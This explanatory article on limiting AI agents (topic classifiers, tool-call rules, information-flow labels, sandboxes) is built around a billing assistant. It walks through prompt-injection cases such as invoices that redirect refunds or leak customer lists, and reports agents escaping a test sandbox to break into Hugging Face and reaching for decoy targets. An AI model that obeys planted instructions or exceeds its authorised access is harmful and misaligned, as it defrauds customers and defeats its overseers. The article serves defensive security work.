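These scores also don't measure how a model responds to harmful requests from its own user, including requests that point to a file. In tests without Opus 5.5's production safeguards, Anthropic found that the model refused malicious agent tasks at the lowest rate of those compared, although it resists planted instructions well. An operator therefore needs separate results for planted instructions and harmful user requests.

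A small test of the billing assistant would use copies of real invoices, each paired with an unaltered copy. Half would contain a planted instruction about billing, and half would contain an off-topic one. All payments should go to dummy accounts. The operator should record the classifier's verdict and the agent's actions separately, and run each invoice perhaps 15 times. The classifier should catch most of the off-topic instructions. If it passes all the billing instructions, it is working as designed, and the number of refunds that reach the wrong dummy account shows how much the operator is relying on the main model.

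## Limiting actions and data instead

An instruction in an invoice to redirect a refund is about billing, so a billing assistant's topic classifier lets it through. But the assistant's refund call has to include a bank account, and ordinary software can check whether that account belongs to the customer. This check is an action limit, which restricts the tools an agent may call and the arguments it may use. A data limit restricts which data the agent may read and where that data may go.

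### From fewer tools to checks on every call

The simplest way to limit an agent's actions is to leave out a tool. If the billing assistant has no refund tool, no wording can make it issue a refund. An operator can remove a tool permanently or for one task at a time. The 2024 benchmark AgentDojo includes a defence called the tool filter, in which a language model chooses the tools that the user's task requires before the agent starts, and software removes the rest. If a customer only wanted a copy of her invoice, the assistant would have no tool for paying anyone.

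As Shi, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *Progent*, a filter that ignores a tool call's arguments has to either block the tool completely or allow every use of it. An assistant that handles refunds needs the refund tool, so such a filter would let it send any amount anywhere.

The operator can also build a narrower tool. If the refund tool has no argument for the destination and always pays the original card, the agent can't redirect the money. This design takes little work and removes the need to check the destination. It isn't enough when the permitted values depend on the customer's records or on what the agent has already done. In those cases, software has to check each call against a rule before running it.

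### A rule for the refund tool

Suppose the billing assistant's refund tool does accept a destination, because some customers have closed the card they paid with. The company could write this rule:

```
allow issue_refund(invoice, amount, destination) if
    the invoice belongs to the signed-in customer
    and amount <= amount paid - amount already refunded
    and amount <= $200
    and destination is an account the company has verified as hers
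otherwise block
```

The customer paid $49 on invoice 1042 and has had no refund. The assistant makes one call that refunds $49 to her card. A line planted in the invoice causes it to make another call, which refunds $49 to account 7731, an account nobody at the company has seen before.

| Condition | $49 to her card | $49 to account 7731 |
|---|---|---|
| Her invoice | Yes | Yes |
| Within the unrefunded amount ($49) | Yes | Yes |
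| No more than $200 | Yes | Yes |
| Verified account | Yes | No |
| Verdict | Allow | Block |

A rule that checks only the agent's calls gives the same verdict on the same call, whatever text led to it. A planted line could be polite, urgent, in Hindi or presented as company policy, but it can affect the verdict only by changing the call. A topic classifier scores the text itself, so a new wording can change its verdict even when the resulting call is identical.

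This only works if the facts the rule checks come from a source the agent can't influence. For example, the identity of the signed-in customer has to come from the login system. If the assistant supplies it as an argument, anyone who can persuade the assistant can also satisfy the rule.

The rule also permits some harmful calls. A customer who was charged correctly can claim that the charge was a duplicate, and a $49 refund to her own card meets every condition. The company could add a condition that its records show two matching payments, but there may be no record to check when a customer says the software crashed. In such cases the rule can only limit the loss. Its $200 limit applies to each call, so the company also needs a limit on each customer's total refunds.

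### Rules that a language model writes

Writing rules by hand for every task is slow, and *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent's hand-written policies as error-prone. Progent can instead have a language model write them. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice:

1. From the request, a model writes a first policy that allows only a search for that email.
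2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack. The model proposes new rules that allow the agent to read mail, look up the user's Slack name and post there.
3. An SMT solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares the two policies. The new one allows more, so it needs approval.
4. Once the agent has found the user's Slack name, the model proposes restricting posts to that name. This only narrows the policy, so Progent applies it automatically.
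5. A message in the inbox contains a planted instruction to forward the mail to a stranger. If the model falls for it and proposes allowing outgoing email, the solver detects an expansion, and whoever approves expansions can refuse.

The solver can detect that a policy has grown but not whether the growth is justified. A person or a model has to judge that by reading ordinary language, and has to write the first policy the same way. An ambiguous request can therefore produce a rule that is too broad, and the software will enforce it exactly as written.

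Model-written rules still did well in Progent's own tests. On AgentDojo, they cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though the approver accepted every expansion. When a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion, the rate fell to zero. On another benchmark, ASB, model-written rules cut the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools with names and descriptions so close to those of legitimate tools that Shi and colleagues doubted a person could tell them apart without knowing in advance which to trust. Hand-written rules based on that knowledge stopped them all.

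### Shells, isolation and networks

A refund call has three short arguments, but a shell, the tool through which an agent types commands to a computer, has one argument that can contain almost any program. A rule that allows the shell therefore allows nearly everything. A rule that searches the command for forbidden words brings back the rewording problem, because many different commands can have the same effect. An agent can also write a script in one step and run it in another, so the harmful command may be only the script's name.

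Isolation limits what an agent's actions can affect. The agent runs in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the rest of the computer, and can reach only the files and network addresses that the operator provides. However a script is written, it can't send data to a blocked address. But a sandbox doesn't stop the agent from misusing the access it has. For example, an agent that is allowed to email customers can still send them false information.

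Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *Kairos*, add a monitor at the sandbox's edge:

1. Every file change and network request passes through the monitor, whether it came from a tool call or a script.
2. A written policy releases those whose contents come from trusted sources and may go to that destination.
3. The monitor holds doubtful ones. A file change stays in a copy that only the agent can see, and an outgoing request waits.
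4. The agent usually carries on with its work, and its later steps may reveal what the held change was for.
5. A second language model, or a person, releases or discards the change before it becomes permanent.

Waiting helps because harmless and harmful work often begin the same way. A setup guide may tell a coding agent to install a script that runs whenever someone saves a new version of the code. Many good guides do this. If the script then tries to send out a private key, the policy blocks the request, and the attempt is good grounds for the second model to discard the script too. The checks take about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.2 per network request, although consulting the second model takes longer.

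However, a refund leaves the sandbox as a web request. The monitor can check where the request is going and where its contents came from, but a rule about unpaid balances is harder to write at that level. The billing company would want to put the refund rule on the tool and also limit network access at the sandbox's edge.

### Asking a person first

GitHub Copilot Chat, a programming assistant, reads files without asking but needs the user's approval for other tool calls. Requiring approval is the most flexible way to limit actions, because a person can weigh facts that the rules don't cover.

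OpenAI combined approvals with other limits when it launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025. The model was far from reliable on its own: in tests with the visual browser, it resisted 78% of attempts to steal data already in the conversation and 67% of attempts that required it to fetch the data first. OpenAI therefore restricted what the agent could do:

- The terminal could make only GET requests, the kind that fetch material, and only for images, certain datasets and associated information.
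- The agent asked the user to confirm before actions with outside effects, such as a purchase or an email.
- In sensitive places, such as a bank's website, "watch mode" paused the agent if the user became inactive or left the conversation.
- The agent couldn't visit certain websites associated with harmful or illicit activities, and ChatGPT's memory was off so that nobody could extract data from it.

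The agent asked for confirmation in 91.0% of the cases where it should have. Among the most critical actions, the rate was 100% for financial transactions and permission changes, and 99.9% for high-stakes messages. OpenAI considers 91.0% an underestimate because of flaws in the test. If the figure were accurate and errors were independent, an agent taking ten such actions would have a 1 − 0.91¹⁰ ≈ 61% chance of skipping at least one confirmation.

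OpenAI relied on training the model to ask, so even a rate of 100% in a test does not guarantee that it will always do so. A rule in the payment software that held every transaction until the user clicked a button would not depend on the model's judgement. The terminal restriction was much closer to such a rule.

OpenAI said at launch that it might revisit the terminal limits, watch mode and the memory ban. For GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI relied more on its monitor for unauthorised behaviour, which can pause a task for the user to review, so the agent is no longer alone in deciding when to involve a person. OpenAI didn't say in its announcement which of the 2025 restrictions still apply. It did report that Astra never tried to get around an automatic reviewer in a test that began just after the reviewer had denied one of the agent's actions.

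People who see dozens of harmless approval requests start clicking "yes" without reading them, which researchers call confirmation fatigue. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a user approves 999 harmless ones for each one she should reject. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, suggest asking the user about the source instead of each action. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can vouch for the email once instead of approving ten calls. That saves nine interruptions, but a single careless approval covers all ten actions.

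### Credentials and labels

The company can also limit the data its billing assistant can reach by restricting the credential the assistant uses to log in to the company's systems. That credential could cover only the signed-in customer's invoices and expire when the conversation ends. The assistant then couldn't read another customer's records, even if it tried to follow a planted instruction to do so.

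Read-only access prevents an agent from changing or deleting data, but the agent can still leak whatever it reads. An assistant with read-only access to every invoice and permission to send email could send them all to a stranger. To prevent this without removing either permission, the system must track where data came from and who may receive it.

Information-flow control does this with labels. Each piece of data carries one, and anything the agent makes from several pieces inherits the restrictions of them all. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe may read one document, and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read another. Only Ben and Chloe may read a summary of both:

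{Ana, Ben, Chloe} ∩ {Ben, Chloe, Dev} = {Ben, Chloe}

If the agent tries to email the summary to Ana, the software blocks the call. Another label records whether the data is trusted. Anything made partly from untrusted data is also untrusted, so one paragraph from a stranger's web page makes a whole report untrusted.

### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

CaMeL, a system Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, prevents untrusted text from changing an agent's plan. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) illustrates CaMeL with an agent that has to find Bob's email address in a channel's messages and send him the time of a meeting.

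1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request but none of the messages. It writes the whole plan as a short program: read the channel, extract Bob's address, send the message.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It reads the channel and stores the messages in a variable, with a label for their source and permitted readers.
3. A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the messages and returns an email address.
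4. The interpreter stores the address with a label showing that it came from the channel.
5. Before sending, the interpreter passes the tool, its arguments and their labels to a policy, which allows or denies the call.

A planted instruction in the channel can reach only the quarantined model. It might make that model return the wrong address, but it can't add a step that deletes Bob's files, because the plan already exists. The policy has to block the wrong address. If it does so by accepting recipients only from trusted sources, it also blocks Bob's real address, since both addresses came from the channel.

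CaMeL normally detects a blocked step only on reaching it, possibly after several other steps have taken effect. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, maps every route the program could take and checks each one against written rules before any tool runs. For the billing assistant, a rule might be that no plan issues a refund before looking up the original payment. If a route breaks the rule, the software returns that route to the privileged model, which can repair the plan. This helps prevent tasks from stopping halfway, although conditions that depend on actual values still can't be checked until the program runs.

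CaMeL's guarantee covers one agent. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and found that a planted instruction could still redirect the group. One agent had included untrusted text in a message to another, which treated the whole message as instructions from its user. Their fix is to send instructions and data separately and keep the labels attached.

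On a version of AgentDojo for several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the remedy. The last difference is small, but the benchmark's attacks weren't aimed at this weakness. An attack that Peters-Gill and colleagues built to exploit it did succeed against individually protected agents.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen have a related problem because their plans need branches, such as what to do if a login page appears. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) finds that an attacker who controls part of the screen may be able to steer the agent into the wrong branch. This can cause harm without breaking the guarantee, because every step was in the original plan.

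### How FIDES tracks labels

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, which also hides untrusted data from the main model but lets that model plan one step at a time. With FIDES, the billing assistant could read a customer's email and, if she asks for a call, put one in the calendar.

1. The email tool returns the message with labels. The company's own timestamp is trusted and the body, which anyone could have written, is untrusted.
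2. FIDES compares each label with that of the conversation so far. It shows the model the timestamp and replaces the body with the name of a variable.
3. The model can pass that name to another tool, for instance to forward the message, without reading the contents.
4. To find out whether the customer wants a call, the model puts the question to a quarantined model that can answer only yes or no.
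5. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date and time into another variable, and the main model passes it to the calendar tool.
6. Before the call runs, a policy engine checks the labels of the decision to make it and of its arguments.

The yes-or-no answer came from untrusted text, so a strict policy would block the calendar entry. Costa and colleagues let the label record the answer's type as well. A policy can then accept a yes or no from an untrusted source, because an attacker could control only one bit, whereas a free-text answer could contain instructions. Accepting even a yes or no is still unsafe if "yes" would issue a refund.

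The main model may also open the variable and read the email directly. Doing so marks the rest of the conversation as untrusted, and the policy blocks any later action that requires trust. CaMeL's privileged model can't do this because it writes its plan before any data arrives.

FIDES applies two basic rules. An agent may take a consequential action only if trusted data led to it, and may send data only to people allowed to read it. An operator can require either or both. The second rule alone wouldn't stop a planted instruction from triggering an email, but it would keep confidential data from reaching the attacker.

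### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo simulates a bank, a travel agency, a Slack workspace and an office suite. It has 97 ordinary tasks. The original release has 629 cases that pair a task with an instruction planted in something the agent reads, and a later version has 949. An attack succeeds if the agent carries out the planted instruction.

*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) recalculated the tool filter's results from AgentDojo's published logs, using 76 of the tasks. Hempel and colleagues ran Progent, CaMeL and Kairos themselves.

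| Defence | Agent's model | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-4o | 45.7% | 67.1% |
| Tool filter | GPT-4o | 6.5% | 69.7% |
| None | GPT-4.1 | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Progent | GPT-4.1 | 11.5% | 78.2% |
| CaMeL | GPT-4.1 | 0.2% | 38.0% |
| Kairos | GPT-4.1 | 2.7% | 85.1% |

The tool filter is simple, but it stopped about six in seven of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Costa and colleagues found nearly the same proportion when they ran it, with successful attacks falling from 152 to 20. The remaining attacks presumably use tools that the task also needs, which a filter can't remove.

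Progent's 11.5% is much worse than the 1.0% its developers reported. The two studies used different models to run the agent and to write the rules, and Shi and colleagues also added some general rules. It isn't clear which difference mattered most, but an operator shouldn't expect 1.0% without testing.

CaMeL stopped nearly every attack but completed fewer than half as many tasks as the unguarded agent. FIDES shows a similar trade-off. With its policies on, no genuine attack succeeded, but it completed about 50% of tasks averaged over the four settings, against 84% for an ordinary agent with no policies. Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES's completion rate was 8 percentage points higher than that of an ordinary agent under the same policies. That comparison is fair for someone who has already decided to enforce the policies, but the fall from 84% to 50% is more relevant to someone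 still deciding. A stronger reasoning model recovered part of that fall.

Some of that loss was intended. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids when a stranger could have written the file.

Kolluri and colleagues argue that these comparisons are unfair to label tracking, because a careful company would have someone approve each payment an unguarded agent makes. When they counted only tasks completed without any approval, an ordinary agent running on o3-mini completed 24.3% and FIDES 50.1%. PRUDENTIA, a version of FIDES that tells the model about the policies so that it can plan around them, completed 59.1%. This argument is strong for companies that require approvals, but it matters less to those that don't. The study also assumes that reviewers never approve an attack.

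Kairos kept almost all of the agent's usefulness, mainly because of the second model that decides the doubtful cases. When Hempel and colleagues removed that model and refused every action the written policy couldn't approve, task completion fell from 85.1% to 42.7%, and the rate of successful attacks hardly changed. But the second model reads untrusted text, so an attacker can try to manipulate it. In a separate test, where an automated attacker rewrote its instructions over six rounds, 8.8% of attacks succeeded. Those attacks targeted tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the second model mistook the document's instructions for the user's. AgentDojo simulates its tools in software, so it tested Kairos's decisions but not its sandbox.

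### What newer models change

AgentDojo's standard attack now rarely works on some models, even without a defence. *AutoDojo* (2026) ran it on three of the four settings and found success rates of 58.6% against GPT-4o mini, 22.6% against DeepSeek V4 Flash, 6.9% against GPT-5.4 mini and 0.3% against Claude Haiku 4.5. Developers have probably trained newer models on this widely known attack, so a low rate may not carry over to unfamiliar attacks.

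When a model already resists attacks, a defence has little left to prevent on this test, and its drawbacks are easier to see. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested a list of approved payees with Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Flash on 20 banking cases. No attack succeeded against either model, with or without the list. The list blocked seven calls that served the attacker, but it also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, which reduced completion from 100% to 80%. A single payment can have that effect only if the test contained about five distinct tasks, so 80% is a very rough figure. Fable 5 also completed none of its tasks when a planted instruction was present and no defence was in use, so an attacker who can't redirect an agent may still be able to stop it working.

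A company can test whether its rules work with any model by assuming that the model has already failed. *Bounded Agents* (2026) does this by directly inserting the attacker's tool call into the agent's work after its first legitimate call. The billing company could submit refunds to unverified accounts in the same way and check that the rule blocks every one.

### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

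An agent paying a known bill can work out every step from the request, but one buying something online may find halfway through that it has to log in with a code sent to the user's email. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as requiring this kind of replanning. It introduces 60 tasks that all require it, each including at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a request to log in. Pairing these tasks with planted instructions produces 560 attack cases. The table gives results with GPT-4o as the agent's model. DRIFT is another system that plans first, but it can revise its limits along the way.

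| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8% | 53.3% |
| Tool filter | 4.2% | 8.3% |
| Progent | 1.7% | 6.7% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |
| DRIFT | 0.8% | 30.0% |
| Kairos | 1.7% | 51.7% |

The tool filter removed tools before anyone knew they would be needed, and CaMeL couldn't complete any tasks with a plan fixed at the start. Progent had trouble choosing permissions for the larger number of tools, and its mistakes accumulated until it had blocked almost everything useful. The low attack rates in these rows are therefore unimpressive, because an attacker has little to redirect when the agent does almost nothing.

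The Kairos result, which Hempel and colleagues added later, is much better, but completion dropped to 37.1% under attack, compared with 55.5% for the unguarded agent. Later steps sometimes depended on a change that the monitor was still holding. Tasks that had to continue past one held change kept 90% of their usual completion rate, and those with two or more kept 62%.

The billing assistant is closer to AgentDojo's simple tasks. Its work follows a few known patterns, so the company can write rules for them once and seldom block a real refund. The work of a general assistant that shops, makes bookings and writes code doesn't follow a few known patterns, so strict limits will block far more legitimate requests.

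### Harm in the answer itself

None of these systems controls what the agent tells its user. Suppose a planted line makes the billing assistant tell a customer that she owes another $500 and should phone a certain number to pay. No rule applies, because the assistant has only written a reply and hasn't called the refund tool or opened a forbidden record.

Shi and colleagues say that Progent doesn't address attacks that affect only text, and Hempel and colleagues exclude them from Kairos's aims. FIDES has the same gap. When Costa and colleagues checked the attacks that AgentDojo had counted as successful, they set aside some that altered a text without changing the agent's actions or leaking anything confidential. Excluding such attacks is reasonable for a system designed to control actions and data, but a customer who believes the false bill could still lose money.

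A rule on tool calls also can't stop a model from answering a user who wants barred information, because the model can explain something dangerous from memory without calling any tool.

### The Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills on a benchmark called ExploitGym, in an environment meant to be isolated. According to OpenAI's incident report, the agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw in supporting software, then broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They had already used the same software in unexpected ways, including to communicate with one another.

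OpenAI had assigned the agents cybersecurity work, and breaking into Hugging Face was also cybersecurity work. A topic limit that permitted the assigned task would have had no basis for blocking the change of target. Action limits are supposed to keep agents out of systems they have no authority over, including the ones these agents entered. But the sandbox failed because the agents could reach flawed software from inside it. Kairos's guarantees would not cover such a case, since they assume that nothing escapes the sandbox.

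OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks, tightened isolation and network controls, and expanded its monitoring. Based on later tests, it believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. If so, the problem was that OpenAI protected an internal test less than its products, even though the agents in that test were told to develop attacks.

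OpenAI built a follow-up test from ExploitGym's hardest tasks. It placed off-limits decoy targets in the surrounding security infrastructure and recorded whether a model tried to reach them instead of solving its assigned problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, did so in 56% of runs. GPT-6 Astra never did, and it still solved some of the tasks legitimately.

The large difference suggests that training can make a model much more likely to stay within its authority. But OpenAI doesn't give the number of runs. If there were 100, a result of zero would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, which is too high to do without a sandbox when thousands of agents are running. The test also resembles the incident that prompted it, so it is weaker evidence about other kinds of temptation. An operator can build a small version of the test for its own agent. The billing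 company could leave a dummy administrator password in a support ticket, ask the assistant for a refund it has no permission to issue, and record whether it tries the password.

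## Choosing the outermost limit for a given agent

An operator who can use all three kinds of limit still has to decide which one to rely on when everything else fails. The billing assistant makes a good test case, because its customers can send it requests that are dangerous in quite different ways. Assume that the company has set up the following:

- The topic limit is an allow-list for billing, and its classifier reads messages, invoices and replies.
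- The action limits are the refund rule and a rule that the assistant may email only the signed-in customer.
- The data limit is a credential that opens only that customer's records.

### Four requests

A customer asks for a good book to read on a flight. The topic limit blocks the question, even though an answer would have cost the company very little. The other limits don't block it, because the assistant calls no tool and opens no record.

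Next, someone signed in as a customer changes the bank account on file and asks for a $49 refund to the new one. The topic limit lets this through because the request is about billing. The data limit has no effect because the assistant needs only that customer's records. The refund rule blocks the payment if the company hasn't verified the new bank account. However, if the company verifies accounts by emailing a link, a thief who has the customer's email password can click it. A safer rule would have a member of staff review any refund to a bank account changed in the last 14 days. The payment system has the date of the change, which a classifier can't work out from the request.

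Another user asks how to make a chemical weapon. The topic limit should block this, and so should a deny-list that covers chemistry. The action and data limits can't help, because the model can answer from what it learned in training. The main model will probably refuse as well, but that isn't guaranteed either.

The last request comes from an invoice. The company prints a purchase order reference on each invoice that customers type themselves, and one customer has typed an instruction to send out the full customer list. The topic limit may well pass it, because a list of customers and what they owe sounds like billing. The email rule stops the assistant from sending the list to a stranger, but not from emailing it to the signed-in customer or showing it to her in the chat, which is all she needs if she wrote the instruction herself. The data limit blocks all of these routes, because the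 assistant can't open other customers' records.

This kind of theft has already happened. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (2025), a list of risks from an open-source security community, describes hidden prompts that turned AI assistants into "silent exfiltration engines".

### The three limits compared

| | Topic limit | Action limit | Data limit |
|---|---|---|---|
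| What it inspects | Whatever text the operator sends to the classifier | Tool calls and their arguments | Who may read a record and where its contents may go |
| Harm it bounds | Dangerous answers on a recognisable subject | Harmful effects, such as a wrong payment | Disclosure of records |
| Kind of bound | Statistical | Code enforces it | Code enforces it |
| Rewording | Can change the verdict | Doesn't matter if the call stays the same | Doesn't matter if the access stays the same |
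| Drift | Often gets through unless the classifier reads the history | Each call still has to pass, but many small calls need a limit on their total | Each access still has to pass, but someone can combine permitted facts |
| Indirect requests | Misses text it never receives, and passes planted text on a permitted subject | Checks the call, whatever text led to it | Checks the access, whatever text led to it |

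A classifier limits how often harm gets through, while a rule in code can limit how large each harm is. Suppose fraudsters make 1,000 attempts to get money out of the billing assistant. A classifier that catches 95% of them lets 50 through, any of which could take $50,000. A cap of $200 per customer might let all 1,000 through, but none would cost more than $200. Dangerous chemistry answers have no equivalent of the $200 cap, because a single complete answer may be enough to cause the harm.

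Code enforces the limit only where code makes the decision. If a person or a second model approves the doubtful cases, those decisions are statistical, as a classifier's are. Code can also contain bugs, as OpenAI found when its agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face.

### A rule of choice

The operator should ask where the damage would occur if a bad request succeeded:

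- If the harm lies in the words the model produces, as with help towards a weapon, use a topic limit.
- If it lies in an effect, such as a payment or a deleted file, use an action limit.
- If it lies in disclosure, use a data limit.

By this rule, a public chatbot with no tools needs a topic limit, a shopping agent needs an action limit, and an assistant that searches medical records needs a data limit. A coding agent may need all three, since it could write malware for its user, delete files and leak a private key.

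To find the possible effects and disclosures, the operator can go through the agent's tools one by one. In the December 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), writes that planted instructions can do whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools. For the billing assistant, that means asking what a thief could do with the refund tool.

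A topic limit will not block harmful text on a permitted subject, such as a false bill. To prevent false bills, the company could have ordinary software insert the balance and payment details into the reply from the company's records, so that the model never writes them.

### The provider's case for a topic limit

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models through an interface that takes in and returns text. When the model writes a tool call, the customer's software usually runs it on the customer's own systems. The provider may see the account number in a refund call, but it has no list of verified accounts. It may not know whether a tool called "transfer" pays a supplier or moves a file. A provider serving millions of users this way therefore can't write the billing company's refund rule.

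The provider also cannot leave dangerous subjects to its customers, because some customers may be seeking dangerous help themselves. Someone who wants a weapon can open an account and write a short program that sends the model questions and gives it no tools. Limits on actions or access to private records don't help here, because the program involves neither. The remaining safeguards are the model's own training, checks on the text and reviews of the account. A check on the text also covers every customer, including small firms that have never thought about biological weapons.

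This is a strong argument for making a topic limit the provider's outermost technical layer, usually with a guard model behind it to decide which requests on the subject are harmful. The argument is weaker when the provider also supplies the tools and can restrict them, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT agent, because the provider then has much less justification for relying on text alone.

### The reply from the deployer's side

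The billing company, by contrast, knows who signed in, what she paid and when her bank details changed, and it decides which tools the assistant has. It can therefore follow the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, which advises putting authorisation in the system that carries out the action instead of asking a language model whether the action is allowed. Here that system is the payment software, which should check every request against the company's policy.

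A written instruction to the assistant is no substitute for an outer limit. In *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (Pogorelec, 2026), AWS and SANS, a security training organisation, describe prompt instructions as suggestions. They recommend "default-deny", which blocks any access the company hasn't expressly allowed.

The provider and the deployer can both be right about which limit is outermost, because that depends on the path the harm takes. A dangerous answer leaves as text, so the last place to stop it is a check on the text. A stolen refund leaves through the payment system, and a stolen customer list leaves through the database. Each path needs its own outermost limit, so one agent can need three of them, run by two companies. The provider's biology classifier can block an answer to a weapons question, but it doesn't protect refunds, which need the deployer's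 refund rule.

This division of labour fails if the deployer doesn't do its part, and a small firm may not know how, though shared tools could help. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* defines points in an agent platform where an operator can attach written policies, which the platform enforces while the agent runs. The aim is for the same policies to work on different platforms.

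### When layers fail together

Adding layers reduces misses most when each layer can block a request on its own and the layers miss different requests. If each classifier misses 10% of barred requests and their misses are independent, two classifiers together miss 1% and three miss 0.1%.

Now suppose that 5% of barred requests fool every classifier of this kind, perhaps because they are in a language that none of the training data covered. To reach 10% overall, each classifier must miss about 5.3% of the rest. Two of them together then miss

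0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 5.3%

and a third lowers this only to about 5.0%. The false alarms keep adding up, however. If each layer wrongly blocks 2% of harmless requests, independently of the others, the third layer raises the total from about 4% to about 6%. It blocks nearly two more harmless requests in every hundred in return for 0.3 percentage points of extra recall. OpenAI's prompt and output checks on GPT-5.6 overlapped in much the same way.

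Layers can share a weakness if they come from the same model or learn from similar training data. If the operator fine-tunes a guard model from the same model it protects, a disguised request that gets past one may get past the other. But Anthropic's probe and its separate classifier both came from Claude models, and their mistakes still differed enough to make combining them worthwhile. Shared training data is harder to notice. If the company uses the same rules to generate the test and the training examples for two classifiers, a gap in the rules will affect all three, and both classifiers will still score well on the test.

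Missing information is a more basic problem. A topic classifier, a guard model and the main model's own training can all screen the request for a refund to a new account, but none of these checks has access to when the account changed, so adding more text classifiers wouldn't help.

A person approving an agent's actions can be misled by the same false information as the agent. *How to fix five critical AI agent security risks*, published by Auth0, which sells approval software, describes an OWASP scenario in which a finance assistant reads a poisoned invoice and recommends an urgent payment to an attacker's account. The manager trusts the assistant's explanation and approves the payment. For the approval to be an independent check, the screen should show the account number, the date it last changed and its owner's name, all taken directly from the company's records.

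### What security bodies recommend

Security bodies that advise companies on deploying agents mainly recommend limiting access. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends minimum privileges, a list of approved tools and human approval for high-impact actions. System designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs approval.

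The agencies also recommend filters, including classifiers trained to detect prohibited behaviour, but only as one layer among several. They expect input controls to "partially mitigate" many common risks.

- An insider asks an update agent to install a security patch and, while it is at it, to clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. Both jobs are computer maintenance, so a topic limit would probably have passed them.
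- A support agent checks its permissions only at start-up. An attacker who has taken over one of its components uses those old permissions to reach account functions, then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

The limit on the support agent's actions relied on stale information. To avoid the same problem, the billing company should check an account's status at every refund, not just at login.

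David C is more sceptical of filters. He advises designers to focus on deterministic limits on what a system can do, meaning limits that don't depend on a language model. He thinks a filter that blocks known attack phrases will fail because attackers can endlessly reword their attacks. He also recommends a principle he credits to an online discussion, that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant reading a customer's purchase order reference could then do only what that customer may do, which doesn't include opening the customer list. Applied strictly, the principle would also block some legitimate work, such as issuing a refund after reading a stranger's email.

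Excessive agency, which covers agents with more tools, permissions or autonomy than they need, was sixth on OWASP's 2025 list of risks for language model applications. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that it ranks third in 2026, behind prompt injection and the disclosure of sensitive information. According to the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), the new ranking draws on thousands of real incidents as well as expert opinion. It doesn't measure how well any defence works.

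US agencies have also written guidance for organisations that train or test very capable agents, which they call "super intelligence" agents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) recommends a strict list of permitted network destinations where possible, with all necessary traffic passing through a monitored gateway. It advises developers to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. It defines a "control incident" as an agent taking significant actions that nobody told it to take, so a theft caused by a planted invoice doesn't count. NIST, the US standards institute, is still drafting its account of deliberate attacks. Hamin (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, lists the public draft as open for comment until 18 December.

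None of this refutes the provider's case. The advice is mainly about cyber security and mostly addresses organisations that control an agent's tools and data, while the provider worries about dangerous answers to users whose software it doesn't control. But the advice is sound for the billing company. The tests on AgentDojo support it as a defence against planted instructions, although the strictest limits also stopped much of the useful work.

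The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners go further and recommend agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, this would rule out the billing assistant, because it handles payment records. That seems too cautious for small refunds to a customer's original card, since mistakes there cost little. But the recommendation is a reasonable objection to letting the assistant pay new accounts without review.

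### Evidence to demand

A vendor or an internal team may still propose a topic limit as the outermost layer. Before accepting it, the operator should ask for:

1. A list of every tool and data source, with the worst thing an attacker could do with each while staying on the permitted subject. If any of these outcomes is unacceptable, the agent needs an action or data limit there, however high the classifier's recall.
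2. Proof of what the classifier reads. Testers can put a harmless marker phrase in a message, a file, a web page, a tool result and a reply, then look for it in the classifier's logs.
3. The counts behind the recall and false positive rates, for traffic like the operator's own and for each sub-topic.
4. Separate results for reworded, disguised, gradual and indirect requests, at the threshold the system will use. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that evaluations of agents can be sensitive to small changes in meaning, so one set of prompts isn't enough.
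5. Results with each layer switched off in turn, to show which barred requests only that layer catches.
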